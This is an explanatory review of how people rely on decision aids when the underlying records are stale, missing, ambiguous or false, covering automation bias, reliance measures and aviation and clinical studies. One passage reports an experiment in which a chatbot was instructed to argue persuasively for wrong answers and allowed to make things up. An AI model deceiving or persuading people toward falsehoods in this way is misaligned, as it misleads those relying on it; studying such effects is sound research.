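# Human reliance on AI decision support when the underlying information is unreliable

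## How an error in the data reaches a decision

A decision aid is a system that gives a person a score, an alert, a reading or a recommendation and leaves the decision to that person. Doctors use aids to choose drugs, pilots use them to diagnose engine trouble, and police officers use them to match faces. Some aids apply fixed rules that engineers wrote, while others use machine learning models, which derive their rules from large collections of past examples. Researchers have been studying how people use such aids since the early 1990s, and in several fields they have found people following an aid when it was wrong.

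Every aid depends on input, such as sensor readings, records, images, or a user's description of a problem. If the input does not match the facts, even a well-built aid can give a wrong answer. For example, Chennamkulath reported in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) that before the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, the site had changed but nobody had adequately updated the military intelligence record.

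Input reliability is how often, and how closely, the input matches the facts it is meant to record. Aid reliability is how often the aid's output is correct, which depends on both the input and the model. A vendor who tests an aid only on clean data learns how well the model performs, but little about how reliable the aid will be in actual use.

### One decision, link by link

Suppose a hospital doctor must choose the dose of an antibiotic that the kidneys clear from the body. A decision aid takes the patient's age, weight and latest kidney test from the hospital record and recommends a dose. This forms a chain from an event to a record, then to a model, a displayed output, a person and an action.

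The patient's kidneys begin to fail on Tuesday night, but the record still holds Monday's blood test, which was normal. The doctor can't tell from the recommendation alone that the record is out of date, but she can find out if the screen shows the date of the test, or if she goes to the bedside and notices that the patient is passing very little urine.

Next the model turns the record into a dose. Even if it does this perfectly, the dose is right for the patient's condition on Monday. The model may also have a fault of its own, perhaps because its makers used data from younger patients. The doctor has little chance of spotting such a fault in a single case, since a bad answer comes out in the same format as a good one. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) lists the assumptions behind the measured accuracy of such systems: plentiful and representative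 data, conditions that stay the same between calibration and use, inputs that nobody has tampered with, and hardware that does not fail. When one of these assumptions is false, the output may show no sign of it. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, a 2019 article on machine learning in medicine, describes how this could happen in a clinic. A usually reliable model is given a kind of case absent from its training examples and confidently predicts a low risk of cancer, and a busy clinician stops considering alternatives.

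The display can omit information that the system still holds. A designer who shows "standard dose" without the date of the blood test removes the one clue that would have prompted the doctor to order a new test. A missing alert can also hide information, because the doctor sees the same blank space whether the software checked the patient's kidney function and found nothing wrong or never received a result.

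The doctor then reads the recommendation while three other patients wait. She may accept it or check it, but if she checks it against the hospital record, she will find the same normal result from Monday. When she places the order, she could mistype it, though a pharmacist might catch the error. The nurse may also give the drug some hours later, when the kidneys have worsened further. Data that was accurate when the doctor decided can therefore be out of date by the time the patient gets the drug, and only a new test or a look at the patient would reveal that.

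In this case, the error starts in the record, and the person who could stop it comes three steps later. Each step in between passes on a conclusion but leaves out some of the evidence for it.

### Four faults in the input, and faults in the model

Input can fail in four ways. Stale input was once correct but no longer is, such as a blood test taken before the patient's condition changed. Missing input was never recorded or never arrived, and the harm depends on whether the software refuses to answer, warns the user, or fills in a normal value without telling the user. Ambiguous input can be read in more than one way. For example, a weight of 90 with no unit could mean kilograms or pounds, which give very different doses. False input was never correct, either because of a mistake, such as a tube that held another patient's blood, or because of deceit.

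Stale, missing, ambiguous and false inputs need to be distinguished because people detect them in different ways. A date on the screen lets a person recognize stale input, or at least suspect it. A visible empty field shows that input is missing. A person can notice ambiguity if she sees the raw entry, but hardly ever if she sees only the result that the software computed from one reading of it. False input is the hardest to detect, because a false entry can look complete, recent and precise, and only evidence from outside the record will reveal the error.

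A fault in the model differs from an error in the data about a particular case, even when bad training data caused the fault. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 people to decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, with help from an aid. One version of the aid had been trained on a balanced set of cases, and the other on a set with too many dengue cases, which pushes a model towards diagnosing dengue. The unbalanced version disrupted people's ability to rely on the aid when it was right and disregard it when it was wrong. Correcting a patient's symptoms would not have fixed this aid, because the flaw came from its training cases.

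That suggests testing whether correcting the input for the case would correct the output. If it would, the fault lies in the input; otherwise, it lies in the model. By this test, the fault in the clinician's unfamiliar case above lies in the model, since the scan was accurate and the model could not handle it.

### Following too much, checking too little, refusing too often

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an aid's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. It leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person acts on wrong output even though other available evidence contradicts it. For example, a doctor orders the standard dose the aid recommends despite having a new, alarming kidney test result. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it. For example, the doctor never looks at the test result because no kidney alert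 appears.

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, further divide the bias into a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, which on their account looks like negligence, people follow the aid without consulting contrary evidence that is easily available. In the strong form, which they treat as a kind of deference to the machine, people have seen that evidence and follow the aid anyway.

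Both forms require that contrary evidence was available. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that a pilot who follows a wrong navigation instruction shows automation bias only if something contradicts it, such as visibly conflicting instruments. They also exclude errors by people whose workload gave them no reasonable chance to check. So if our doctor had only Monday's result and no way of getting another, her wrong decision did not show automation bias. Much of the harm from bad data may come from errors like hers, which advice to "be more critical of the machine" will not prevent.

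Complacency is reduced monitoring of an aid. It concerns a person's attention over a period, while automation bias concerns how they reach a decision, though the two overlap. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch an aid's errors when the aid has been generally reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once, and at the end of a shift.

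People also err in the other direction, by rejecting an aid's output when it is right. This is called under-reliance, and researchers also study it as algorithm aversion. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) traces it to overconfidence in one's own ability, discomfort with automation and distrust after past errors. In a 2026 experiment, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, people who saw an AI tool make more errors used it less. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means following the aid when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

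### Measuring reliance before and after advice

Reliance is a behavior, so a questionnaire about trust, which is an attitude, does not measure reliance. Researchers usually measure it by asking people to answer once on their own and again after seeing the aid's answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which used this method.

The crudest measure is the agreement fraction, the share of decisions that match the aid's. It cannot separate people who relied on the aid from people who would have said the same thing anyway. The switch fraction improves on it by counting only cases in which the person at first disagreed with the aid, and asking in what share of these the person moved over to the aid's answer. It still ignores who was right. Two further ratios, for which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas, take that into account:

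- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases in which the person dropped a wrong answer for correct advice ÷ all cases in which the first answer was wrong and the advice correct.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases in which the person kept a correct answer against wrong advice ÷ all cases in which the first answer was correct and the advice wrong.

RAIR and RSR would both equal 1 for a person with perfectly appropriate reliance. Suppose two people each disagree with an aid on 30 yes-or-no questions, of which the aid has 20 right and 10 wrong. The first switches to the aid's answer on 12 of the 20 and 3 of the 10, for a RAIR of 0.6 and an RSR of 0.7. The second switches on 10 of the 20 and 5 of the 10, for 0.5 on both ratios. Both people switch on 15 of the 30 questions, but the first ends with 19 correct answers and the second with 15, the number expected from tossing a coin. *A Decision Theoretic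 Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) bases a formal definition on this difference, and separates the loss from following an aid too often or too rarely from the loss from failing to tell good advice from bad.

Researchers can also compare people's accuracy before and after they receive wrong advice. Liu (2026) did this in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, using data from earlier experiments. Wrong advice lowered the performance of both non-experts in an art task and professionals in a dermatology task. Simply resisting advice does not solve the problem, because the people in the art task who held up better against wrong advice tended to do worse when the advice was correct.

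RAIR and RSR leave out a kind of error that faulty data can cause. If a bad record misleads both the person and the aid, the person's first answer and the aid's advice are both wrong, and the final answer is usually wrong too. The ratios exclude this case because the person and the aid never disagreed. Raees and Papangelis show that an older scheme, which looks only at the advice and the final answer, would count it as over-reliance. Neither treatment seems right for errors like this, where the person had no better evidence to rely on.

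### A worked example

Suppose an aid's records are sound in 80% of cases and corrupt in the other 20%. The aid is right 95% of the time on sound records and 50% of the time on corrupt ones, which is no better than guessing on a yes-or-no question. Someone who always follows the aid is right in 86% of cases (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.86).

A person who works from independent evidence and is right 75% of the time would be less accurate than the aid if she decided every case. But if she takes over only when the records are known to be corrupt, overall accuracy rises to 91% (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.75). If she has only the same corrupt records to work from, and so is also right just half the time on them, overall accuracy falls back to 86%.

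| Who decides | Right on sound records | Right on corrupt records | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aid, always | 95% | 50% | 86% |
| The person, always, from independent evidence | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| The person on corrupt records only, from independent evidence | 95% | 75% | 91% |
| The person on corrupt records only, from the same records | 95% | 50% | 86% |
| The person on a random fifth of cases, from independent evidence | 91% | 55% | 83.8% |

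The aid gets 14 of every 100 cases wrong, and 10 of those 14 errors come from the 20 cases with corrupt records. A hospital that knew only the average accuracy of 86% would have no reason to treat those 20 cases differently.

The last row of the table shows that a capable person with independent evidence can still reduce overall accuracy. She takes over as many cases as before but doesn't know which ones to choose, so in most of them she overrides an aid that was doing better than she could. In practice, a warning about corrupt records will be imperfect. Let *d* be the share of corrupt records that it catches and *f* the share of sound records that it flags by mistake. The change in overall accuracy is then 0.05*d* − 0.16*f*. Even a warning that catches every corrupt record lowers accuracy if it also flags more than about 31% of the sound ones.

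### When the check shares the fault

The fall from 91% back to 86% is an example of a common-cause error, which the aid and the person checking it share because both use the same faulty source. The term comes from engineering, where the IEC, the international standards body for electrical technology, defines common cause failures as failures of several items, otherwise considered independent, that result from a single cause. The IEC notes that these failures make redundancy less effective, and the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, counts them among the significant reasons why safety systems in nuclear plants are unavailable. Adding a second reader does not help if both readers have the wrong file, just as adding a second pump does not help if both pumps draw on the same flooded power supply.

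The shared source also removes disagreement as a warning sign. In the example, if the aid and the person err independently, they disagree on 50% of the corrupt cases and 27.5% of the sound ones, so disagreement is a fair hint that the record is wrong. If the corrupt record leads both to the same answer, they never disagree on those cases, and their agreement looks like confirmation.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models what happens when people overlook such overlap. In the model, a person and an AI each draw on part of a common pool of information, and the person treats the AI's recommendation as fresh evidence. For example, a doctor who has seen a test result will count it twice if the AI's recommendation is also based on it. With little overlap, the AI still helps. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes decisions worse than no AI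 would. With high overlap, it is always best for either the person or the AI to decide alone. These results are theoretical and assume noisy information, whereas our example has a corrupt record, but the double-counting is the same.

*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) gives an exact limit on how much a person's errors can overlap with an AI's before the AI is no longer guaranteed to help. The limit applies to numerical predictions by a person who does not know how good the AI is. Let δ be the smallest covariance between the AI's prediction and the truth that the person considers possible, γ the largest possible covariance between the person's errors and the AI's, and *n* the share of the variation in the person's own estimates that is noise. A way of using the AI that is guaranteed to help exists only if γ < δ*n*. An accurate person has a small *n*,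 so even slightly shared errors remove the guarantee. The condition is hard to meet. Byun and Wilder compared human forecasts with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 models and found error correlations of 0.96 on one set of forecasting questions and 0.22 on predictions of survey experiments.

Even when people and an AI make different errors, someone has to know which of them to believe. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements on 3,957 items, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Groups of three people were right on 62.5% of items and the AI on 65.3%, but often on different items, so choosing the right source every time would have raised accuracy to 78.0%. The selection methods the team tested averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better single source. People who had help from the AI also gave answers more like the AI's.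 On items that the model Sonnet got wrong, unaided people were right 36.7% of the time, compared with 20.6% for people who saw Sonnet's suggested answers. Shi and colleagues caution that this comparison between conditions does not establish cause, but it is consistent with the worry that an aid can make the person who is supposed to check it less independent.

### Planted errors and faulty input

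Much of the evidence on automation bias comes from planted-error studies, in which researchers make the aid's output wrong but keep the input accurate. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, for example, incorrect computer advice raised prescribing errors by 86.6%, while correct advice cut them by 58.8%. This design is useful because researchers know the right answer, can compare people with and without the aid, and can make sure that evidence against the wrong advice is available.

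A planted-error study measures how often people catch an error that they could have caught. When the input is faulty, people may not have been able to catch the error, because the evidence they would check against may also be corrupt. Such a study also cannot show how often real records are wrong, because the researchers chose the number of errors. In 7 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the AI was simulated, and a simulated aid may have no working data feed that could fail.

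This difference affects estimates of harm. The share of decisions that go wrong through faulty input is the product of three rates: how often the input is faulty, how often the aid is wrong when it is, and how often people follow the aid in those cases. In the worked example, the first two give 20% × 50% = 10% of all cases. If a planted-error study found that people followed wrong advice 40% of the time, that rate would describe people with sound evidence in front of them. Using it here would give 4% of all decisions, which may be too low. A doctor whose only check is the same corrupt record may follow the aid nearly every time, and the share would then be close to 10%.

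Studies that plant errors can also overstate how much people rely on faulty input. Some real faulty input has visible signs, such as an old date or a blurred photograph, and people may be more careful with it than with a planted error that looks normal. Studies of real faulty input include these clues, but investigators often learn of the fault only because something went wrong, and they seldom have a comparison group who faced the same decision with a correct record.

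## Flight simulator experiments on trusting and checking an aid

Psychologists first measured automation bias in flight simulators, where they could control every alert and gauge. In the 1990s, Linda Skitka of the University of Illinois at Chicago and Kathleen Mosier, who worked with NASA's Ames Research Center in California, named the bias and ran a series of experiments on it. Their simulator experiments were planted-error studies, in which participants could catch the aid's mistakes by looking at the other instruments.

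### Students with accurate gauges and an imperfect aid

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the best known of these experiments in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), and Skitka described it in more detail in *Automation*, a final report to NASA. Eighty undergraduates used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving circle, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. If a student didn't respond to a gauge, it returned to normal after ten seconds. Half of the students had an aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding, while the other half had only the map and the gauges.

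Each student faced 100 events. Students who had the aid got no instruction from it on six events and a false instruction on another six. The experimenters had warned these students that the aid could fail in both ways and told them that the map and gauges were always accurate.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed an average of 0.18 (3%). The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six false instructions (65%). All but one of them followed at least one false instruction, and 23% followed all six. There is no comparable figure for the students without the aid, because they had no instructions to follow.

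In the 1999 paper, students with an aid did better over all 100 events than those without one. The abstract states that the unaided students outperformed the aided ones, which is true of the events on which the aid failed. The table gives the average number of correct responses, with the middle row calculated by subtraction.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
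| 12 on which the aid was silent or wrong | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

With the aid, users gave about eleven more correct responses on ordinary events and about six fewer on the events where it failed, so it was worth having, at least if every event mattered equally.

The aid's instructions were right 94% of the time, but the students guessed about 82%. They still followed most of the wrong instructions, so an inflated opinion of the aid does not explain their errors. Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the map and gauges made more errors of both kinds.

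### Did people look?

A person who follows a false instruction may not have looked at the gauges, or may have looked and believed the computer anyway. Skitka used written scenarios to try to distinguish these explanations. Seventy students imagined flying a plane whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other engine was failing. They chose which engine to shut down 18 times, and each time they were told how reliable the computer and the gauges were. They generally followed the more reliable source and, on average, showed no preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that the students who followed false instructions in the simulator had probably not looked at the gauges. The inference is reasonable but indirect, since people reading a scenario are not operating a joystick or working under time pressure.

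If the problem is a failure to look, a second person watching should help. In another simulator experiment, 144 students flew either alone or in pairs, and the co-pilot's duties included watching for events. Some students saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid. Some were told that they must check every instruction, and others were told this and also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them.

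The second crew member, the word "Verify" and the order to check made no detectable difference. Only the training about the errors themselves had an effect. Students who received it still followed 2.59 of six false instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, and they missed as many unannounced events as everyone else.

### Airline pilots and a false fire warning

Students at a desktop computer have little training and nothing at stake, so it matters whether professionals behave the same way. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots who flew "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) described the trials. The pilots made simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. At one point the engine alert system falsely reported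 a fire. During preparation, the experimenters had reminded the pilots that they could check five other indicators of an engine fire.

Virtually all of the pilots shut the engine down. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without further signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. By their own account, then, the danger of a real fire did not justify treating every fire warning as real.

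Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots explaining their decisions were likely to "remember" cues that had not been there. A pilot who sincerely reports seeing several signs of fire may have seen only the alert. Investigators who reconstruct an accident from interviews could therefore conclude that the instruments were faulty when nobody had looked at them.

The experimenters tried to make some pilots feel more accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check more and make fewer errors, whichever group they were in. That comparison was made after the fact, though, and careful pilots may be more likely to describe themselves as accountable.

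Aviation Today also reported an experiment by other researchers that compared two kinds of checklist. An engine was shut down by 25% of pilots with a paper checklist and 75% of crews whose equipment automatically sensed the state of the aircraft. Unlike the false fire warning experiment, this one had a comparison group.

### How a track record changes checking

People also adjust how much they check as they gain experience with an aid. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simulator for four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low, while for the others it switched between low and high reliability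 every ten minutes.

After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were much worse at noticing the malfunctions it missed. The constant condition included a routine with low reliability, so steady performance may make people less watchful even when it is poor. When people had no task other than watching for malfunctions, they did it very well, and changes in the routine's reliability made no difference.

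*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), examined what people look at before they accept an aid's answer. Participants supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, and an aid offered a diagnosis when something broke. The readings needed to verify the diagnosis were hidden, and participants had to click on each one to see it for ten seconds. Most diagnoses took two to four readings to verify, and the clicks let the researchers record whether a participant had opened all, some or none of them.

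In earlier experiments with this kind of task, between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Most of those who did had not opened all the relevant readings, and people who had never seen the aid fail in training checked the least thoroughly. Manzey and colleagues first compared three aids in an experiment with 56 engineering students, some of whom worked without an aid. One aid only gave a diagnosis, another added a list of actions, and a third carried out the actions once the participant confirmed them. All three improved performance when they worked, and automation bias appeared to a similar degree with each.

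Their next experiment followed people over time. A failure of the aid changed behavior more than a stretch of good service did, so trust was quicker to fall than to rise. The results also suggested three different routes to a commission error:

- The person does not open all the readings.
- The person opens them, understands that they contradict the aid, and decides that the aid is right.
- The person opens them but does not take in what they show, which the researchers called "looking-but-not-seeing".

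Looking at a contradictory reading without registering it complicates Skitka's conclusion that people fail to look. It also does not fit neatly into either the weak or the strong form of bias that Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish, because the person has neither skipped the evidence nor knowingly overruled it. A hospital could require staff to open the source record before accepting a recommendation, log full compliance, and still miss errors visible in the record.

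### The paradox of the reliable aid

Together, these results suggest that a more reliable aid makes each of its failures harder to catch, because people have less practice at catching failures and less reason to expect one. A more reliable aid can still let fewer errors through overall. Suppose an aid is wrong in 10 of every 100 cases and its users catch six of those errors, so that four get through. If a better aid is wrong in only two cases and users catch just 20% of its errors, then 1.6 get through. Users are twice as likely to miss each error, but the total that gets through falls by more than half. The total rises only if the share of errors that users miss grows by a larger factor than the number of errors shrinks. In this example, an aid that was wrong in five cases, with the same 20% catch rate, would let through four errors, as many as the original aid.

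An aid can be so unreliable that people do better without it. In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon pooled the results of 20 studies and estimated that this happens below a reliability of about 70%. The figures from Skitka's students allow a rough comparison. The aid raised their average number of correct responses by about 0.13 for each event it handled properly and lowered it by about 0.52 for each event it did not. These effects balance when the aid fails on 20% of events, so if people behaved the same way at every failure rate, that aid would have stopped being useful at a reliability of about 80%. People presumably check a bad aid more, which would lower the threshold towards the pooled estimate.

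More recent work is broadly consistent with a threshold in this region. Bartlett and McCarley gave people aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time (*Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*). Only the 85% and 96% aids improved performance.

A bad aid can make people worse off because they do not always ignore it. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* reports that people may keep depending on an aid whose reliability is below about 75% even when they would do better without it. A single reliability percentage is also a crude guide, because two alert systems with the same number of errors may differ in how many are false alarms and how many are missed events. The paper found missed events more harmful. A system that produced four false alarms for every miss improved both accuracy and performance on a concurrent task.

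The threshold applies to average accuracy, so it can also mislead when the input is unreliable. The aid in the previous section's worked example is right 86% of the time overall, well above the threshold, but only half the time on corrupt records, far below it.

### Is it rational to check less?

Perhaps there is nothing wrong with checking a reliable aid less often. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised this objection in 2000, arguing that nobody can watch every gauge all the time, so a person who misses a failure is not necessarily complacent. To show complacency, researchers would have to show that the person looked less often than an ideal monitor would have. *Automation reliability and decision strategy* (2018) lends the objection some support. It modeled how people search for information and make decisions at different levels of reliability, and concluded that it makes sense to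 adapt one's strategy to that reliability.

The objection is correct but incomplete, because it leaves out the loss from missing an error. For a single recommendation, let *p* be the chance that it is wrong, *q* the chance that a check would expose the error, *L* the loss from acting on the error and *c* the loss from carrying out the check. Checking is worthwhile when *pqL* > *c*. If a check always exposes the error, *L* has to be more than about 17 times *c* for an aid that is wrong 6% of the time, and more than 1,000 times *c* for an aid that is wrong once in a thousand cases.

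By this test the airline pilots should have checked. Glancing at the other fire indicators takes seconds, and shutting down a healthy engine is serious enough to justify a check even if false warnings are very rare. The students are a harder case, because they risked only a lower score and did better overall by using the aid as they did. But they thought that about 18% of its instructions were wrong, so by their own estimate a check was worth making even if an error was only six times as bad as the effort of glancing at a gauge on the same screen. They may have been saving attention for the joystick, but students with the aid tracked the circle no better than students without it.

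When an aid fails by staying silent, it gives the person no recommendation to check, so they have to look for missed events at intervals. Suppose each look causes a loss *c*, the aid misses *λ* events per hour, and an unnoticed event does harm *h* for every hour it lasts. If the person looks every *T* hours, a missed event lasts *T*/2 hours on average, and the total loss per hour is *c*/*T* + *λhT*/2. This is lowest when *T* = √(2*c*/*λh*). An aid that is 100 times more reliable therefore justifies looking only 10 times less often. If the harm from a missed event is also 100 times greater, the person should look as often as before.

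The formula requires the current failure rate, but a track record shows only the past rate. When a sensor breaks or a database stops updating, the failure rate jumps, and the aid's good history provides no warning. A person who chose a rational checking interval the day before would then be checking too rarely. Even an ideal monitor therefore needs some sign of the data's condition, not just the aid's past success.

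### People who should have followed the aid

In other experiments, people relied on an aid too little. In *The effect of known decision support reliability on outcome quality*, Starke and Baber (2020) asked 36 people to detect financial fraud, first on their own and then with an aid that highlighted important sources of information. They told some participants that the aid was 100% reliable, others that it was 90% reliable and others 80%, and gave the rest no figure.

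People who believed the aid was perfect followed it consistently. Their median score rose to 100%, and they took half as long and looked at half as many sources. In every other group, the person and the aid together did worse than the aid would have done alone. Someone told that an aid is 90% reliable can score about 90% by following it every time, but these participants preferred their own judgement, which was significantly worse. The 36 participants were split into four small groups, so the difference between 100% and 90% may be less sharp than it looks.

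More than one study supports the general result. Bartlett and McCarley found that even people whose aids helped them fell well short of the best performance possible with those aids. McCarley (2020) tested an aid with a sensitivity (*d′*) of 3, which corresponds to about 93% correct on an evenly balanced yes-or-no task. People who used it performed almost as poorly as the least efficient strategies in the comparison, and they used the aid less effectively than people working in pairs used each other's input.

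Workload is probably part of the reason people trusted the aid too much in the simulator and too little in the fraud task. The simulator students had a joystick to manage, so following the aid saved them effort, whereas the people looking for fraud had nothing else to do. The quality of people's own evidence also matters. Students who read the gauges had better evidence than the aid's message, but in the fraud task the aid was the better judge, and people lowered their accuracy by relying on their own judgment. Making people more skeptical would therefore have helped the students and made fraud detection worse. Designers have tried showing an aid's confidence in each answer so that people can tell when to be skeptical, and the next section covers the results.

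### Assistants that are wrong every time

In all the experiments so far, the aid was right at least some of the time. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot that was wrong on every question it discussed until the last. People answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and facts, and said how confident they were. They then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot and answered those again. On the first four, a "helpful" chatbot always argued for the correct answer and an "unhelpful" one always argued for the wrong answer. On the fifth, the chatbot always disagreed with the person, and the researchers recorded how often the person switched to its answer.

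| Final question | Told the right answer after each conversation? | Switched to helpful assistant | Switched to unhelpful assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| One the person was unsure of | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One the person was unsure of | No | 90% | 89% |
| One the person had confidently right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| One the person had confidently right | No | 38% | 48% |

The 61% in the first row is striking because these people had just seen the assistant proved wrong four times in a row, but some of that switching would have happened by chance. The researchers had picked the question on which each person was least confident, with an average confidence of only 21%. They estimated that a person with confidence *C* (as a fraction) would switch by chance (1 − *C*)/2 of the time, which comes to about 40% here. The assistant's influence was therefore the difference between 40% and 61%. On the fourth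 question, where people started out much more confident, only 35% of those who disagreed with the unhelpful assistant switched to its answer. People had learned to distrust the assistant, but that distrust did not fully stop them from following it on a question they knew little about.

People who never learned the right answers did not calibrate their trust at all. After four consecutive wrong answers, the unhelpful assistant was still as persuasive to them as the helpful one. Even among people who started with a confident, correct answer, it persuaded 48% of those without feedback to abandon that answer, compared with 21% of those who had received feedback. In that row, the unhelpful assistant was more persuasive than the helpful one, but the difference was not statistically significant.

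These planted errors are unusual because the researchers had instructed the model to persuade people and allowed it to make things up. An aid that is wrong because of a stale record does not normally try to persuade anyone. In one version of the experiment, the assistant gave only a one-line answer with no reasons, and just 6% of people who had seen an unhelpful assistant fail then gave up a confident, correct answer because of it. The finding about feedback applies more readily to aids that use stale records. A doctor whose aid works from an old blood test may not learn for days that the dose was wrong, if she learns at all, and a patient can deteriorate for many other reasons.

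Jones and colleagues expected people to start out wary and defer to the assistant only once it had earned their trust, but mostly the opposite happened. In a final experiment comparing a chatbot with human advisors, people who disagreed with the chatbot on the first question switched to its answer 83% of the time, compared with 50% for human advisors. The chatbot had no track record at that point.

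## Aids that work from uncertain weather and sensor data

The experimenters guaranteed that the gauges in Skitka's simulator were completely reliable, but pilots in bad weather have no such guarantee. A forecast of where a thunderstorm will be in an hour is an estimate, and so is a computer's figure for how much ice has formed on a tail that the crew cannot see. An aid that works from estimates can be wrong even when it is working properly, and its users may have little idea how much to trust its answers.

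### A route planner with no allowance for doubt

Airline pilots often have to change their route after takeoff because a storm has moved. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, gave this task to 30 airline pilots with an average of 9,300 commercial flight hours. Ten pilots sketched routes on a weather map while the software calculated fuel and arrival time. Ten others could also ask the computer for the shortest route within limits they set on turbulence and rain. The remaining ten had both functions, and at the start of each case the computer also showed them a route that avoided all forecast turbulence and rain.

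The software searched for routes as if the forecast were certain. On a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, this produced a bad proposal. Storm cells with tops as high as 43,000 feet lay across the flight path, and the aircraft could climb only to 33,000. The software proposed going east, through a gap between two large, severe cells. The flight would be smooth if the forecast held, but summer storms in Texas are notoriously changeable, and the two cells could grow and join. The software chose this route because its limits required a perfectly smooth forecast. When a pilot relaxed them to allow light turbulence and rain, it proposed a safer route to the west.

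The table shows the choices on this flight and on an easier one from Portland to Northbrook, near Chicago. The pilots who only sketched never saw the computer's routes, so their figures show how many arrived at the same route on their own.

| Version of the tool (10 pilots each) | Portland: chose the computer's route | Portland: drew up routes on both sides of the storm | Cheyenne: chose the poor eastern route | Cheyenne: drew up routes in more than one direction |
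|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketching only | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Computer route on request | 9 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Computer route shown automatically | 9 | 0 | 4 | 9 |

Smith, McCoy and colleagues' *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a NASA report on the experiment, stated that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor route. The ratio is correct, but it compares four pilots with one. If the designs made no difference, the probability of a gap at least that large would be about 0.3 by an exact test. Because the pilots thought aloud as they worked, the experiment is better evidence of how they came to accept the route than of how many pilots would accept it.

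On the Portland flight, seeing a proposal early narrowed the pilots' search. None of the 20 pilots who had computer routes worked out a route on the other side of the storm, and most accepted the proposal after viewing it on the national map. Pilots who sketched had to choose each leg separately, so they zoomed in on the point where the route could turn towards the destination and saw how close the turn came to the forecast storm. Several asked aloud what would happen if the storm moved. Six of them flew further north to be safe. All the routes in this case were reasonable, so nobody was worse off, but the software had removed the step at which pilots began to doubt the forecast. Layton and colleagues, who designed both the tool and the test, acknowledge that they had not foreseen this effect.

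On the Cheyenne flight, nine of the ten pilots who were automatically shown the computer's proposal drew up alternatives, more than in either other group, yet four still took the eastern route it proposed. Several of them had drawn the western route and rejected it only because it passed through moderate turbulence on the last third of the flight. They then returned to the computer's route without considering what the storms on either side of it might do. One of these pilots said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route. A log of their actions would have shown conscientious checking, but they held the alternative to a stricter standard than the proposal.

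In *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, Smith et al. (1997) reported results for 27 airline dispatchers as well as the 30 pilots. They concluded that an early recommendation affects both how people assess the situation and which option they pick. Designers who know their software has blind spots usually keep a person in charge as a safeguard, but that safeguard is weaker if the software has already shaped the person's view of the situation.

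Removing the proposals also had drawbacks. On another flight, four of the ten pilots who only sketched routes went south of a storm into headwinds, which took about eight minutes longer and burned 3% more fuel than going north. Three of the four had never looked at the wind map. Of the 20 pilots with computer routes, 19 went north. The one sketching pilot who chose the poor route out of Cheyenne had planned it leg by leg, without comparing the eastern and western routes as a whole. Layton and colleagues suggested that the computer should show the best route on each side of a storm, so that pilots would have to examine the weather to choose between them. They did not test this, and they warned that pilots might then fail to consider any other routes.

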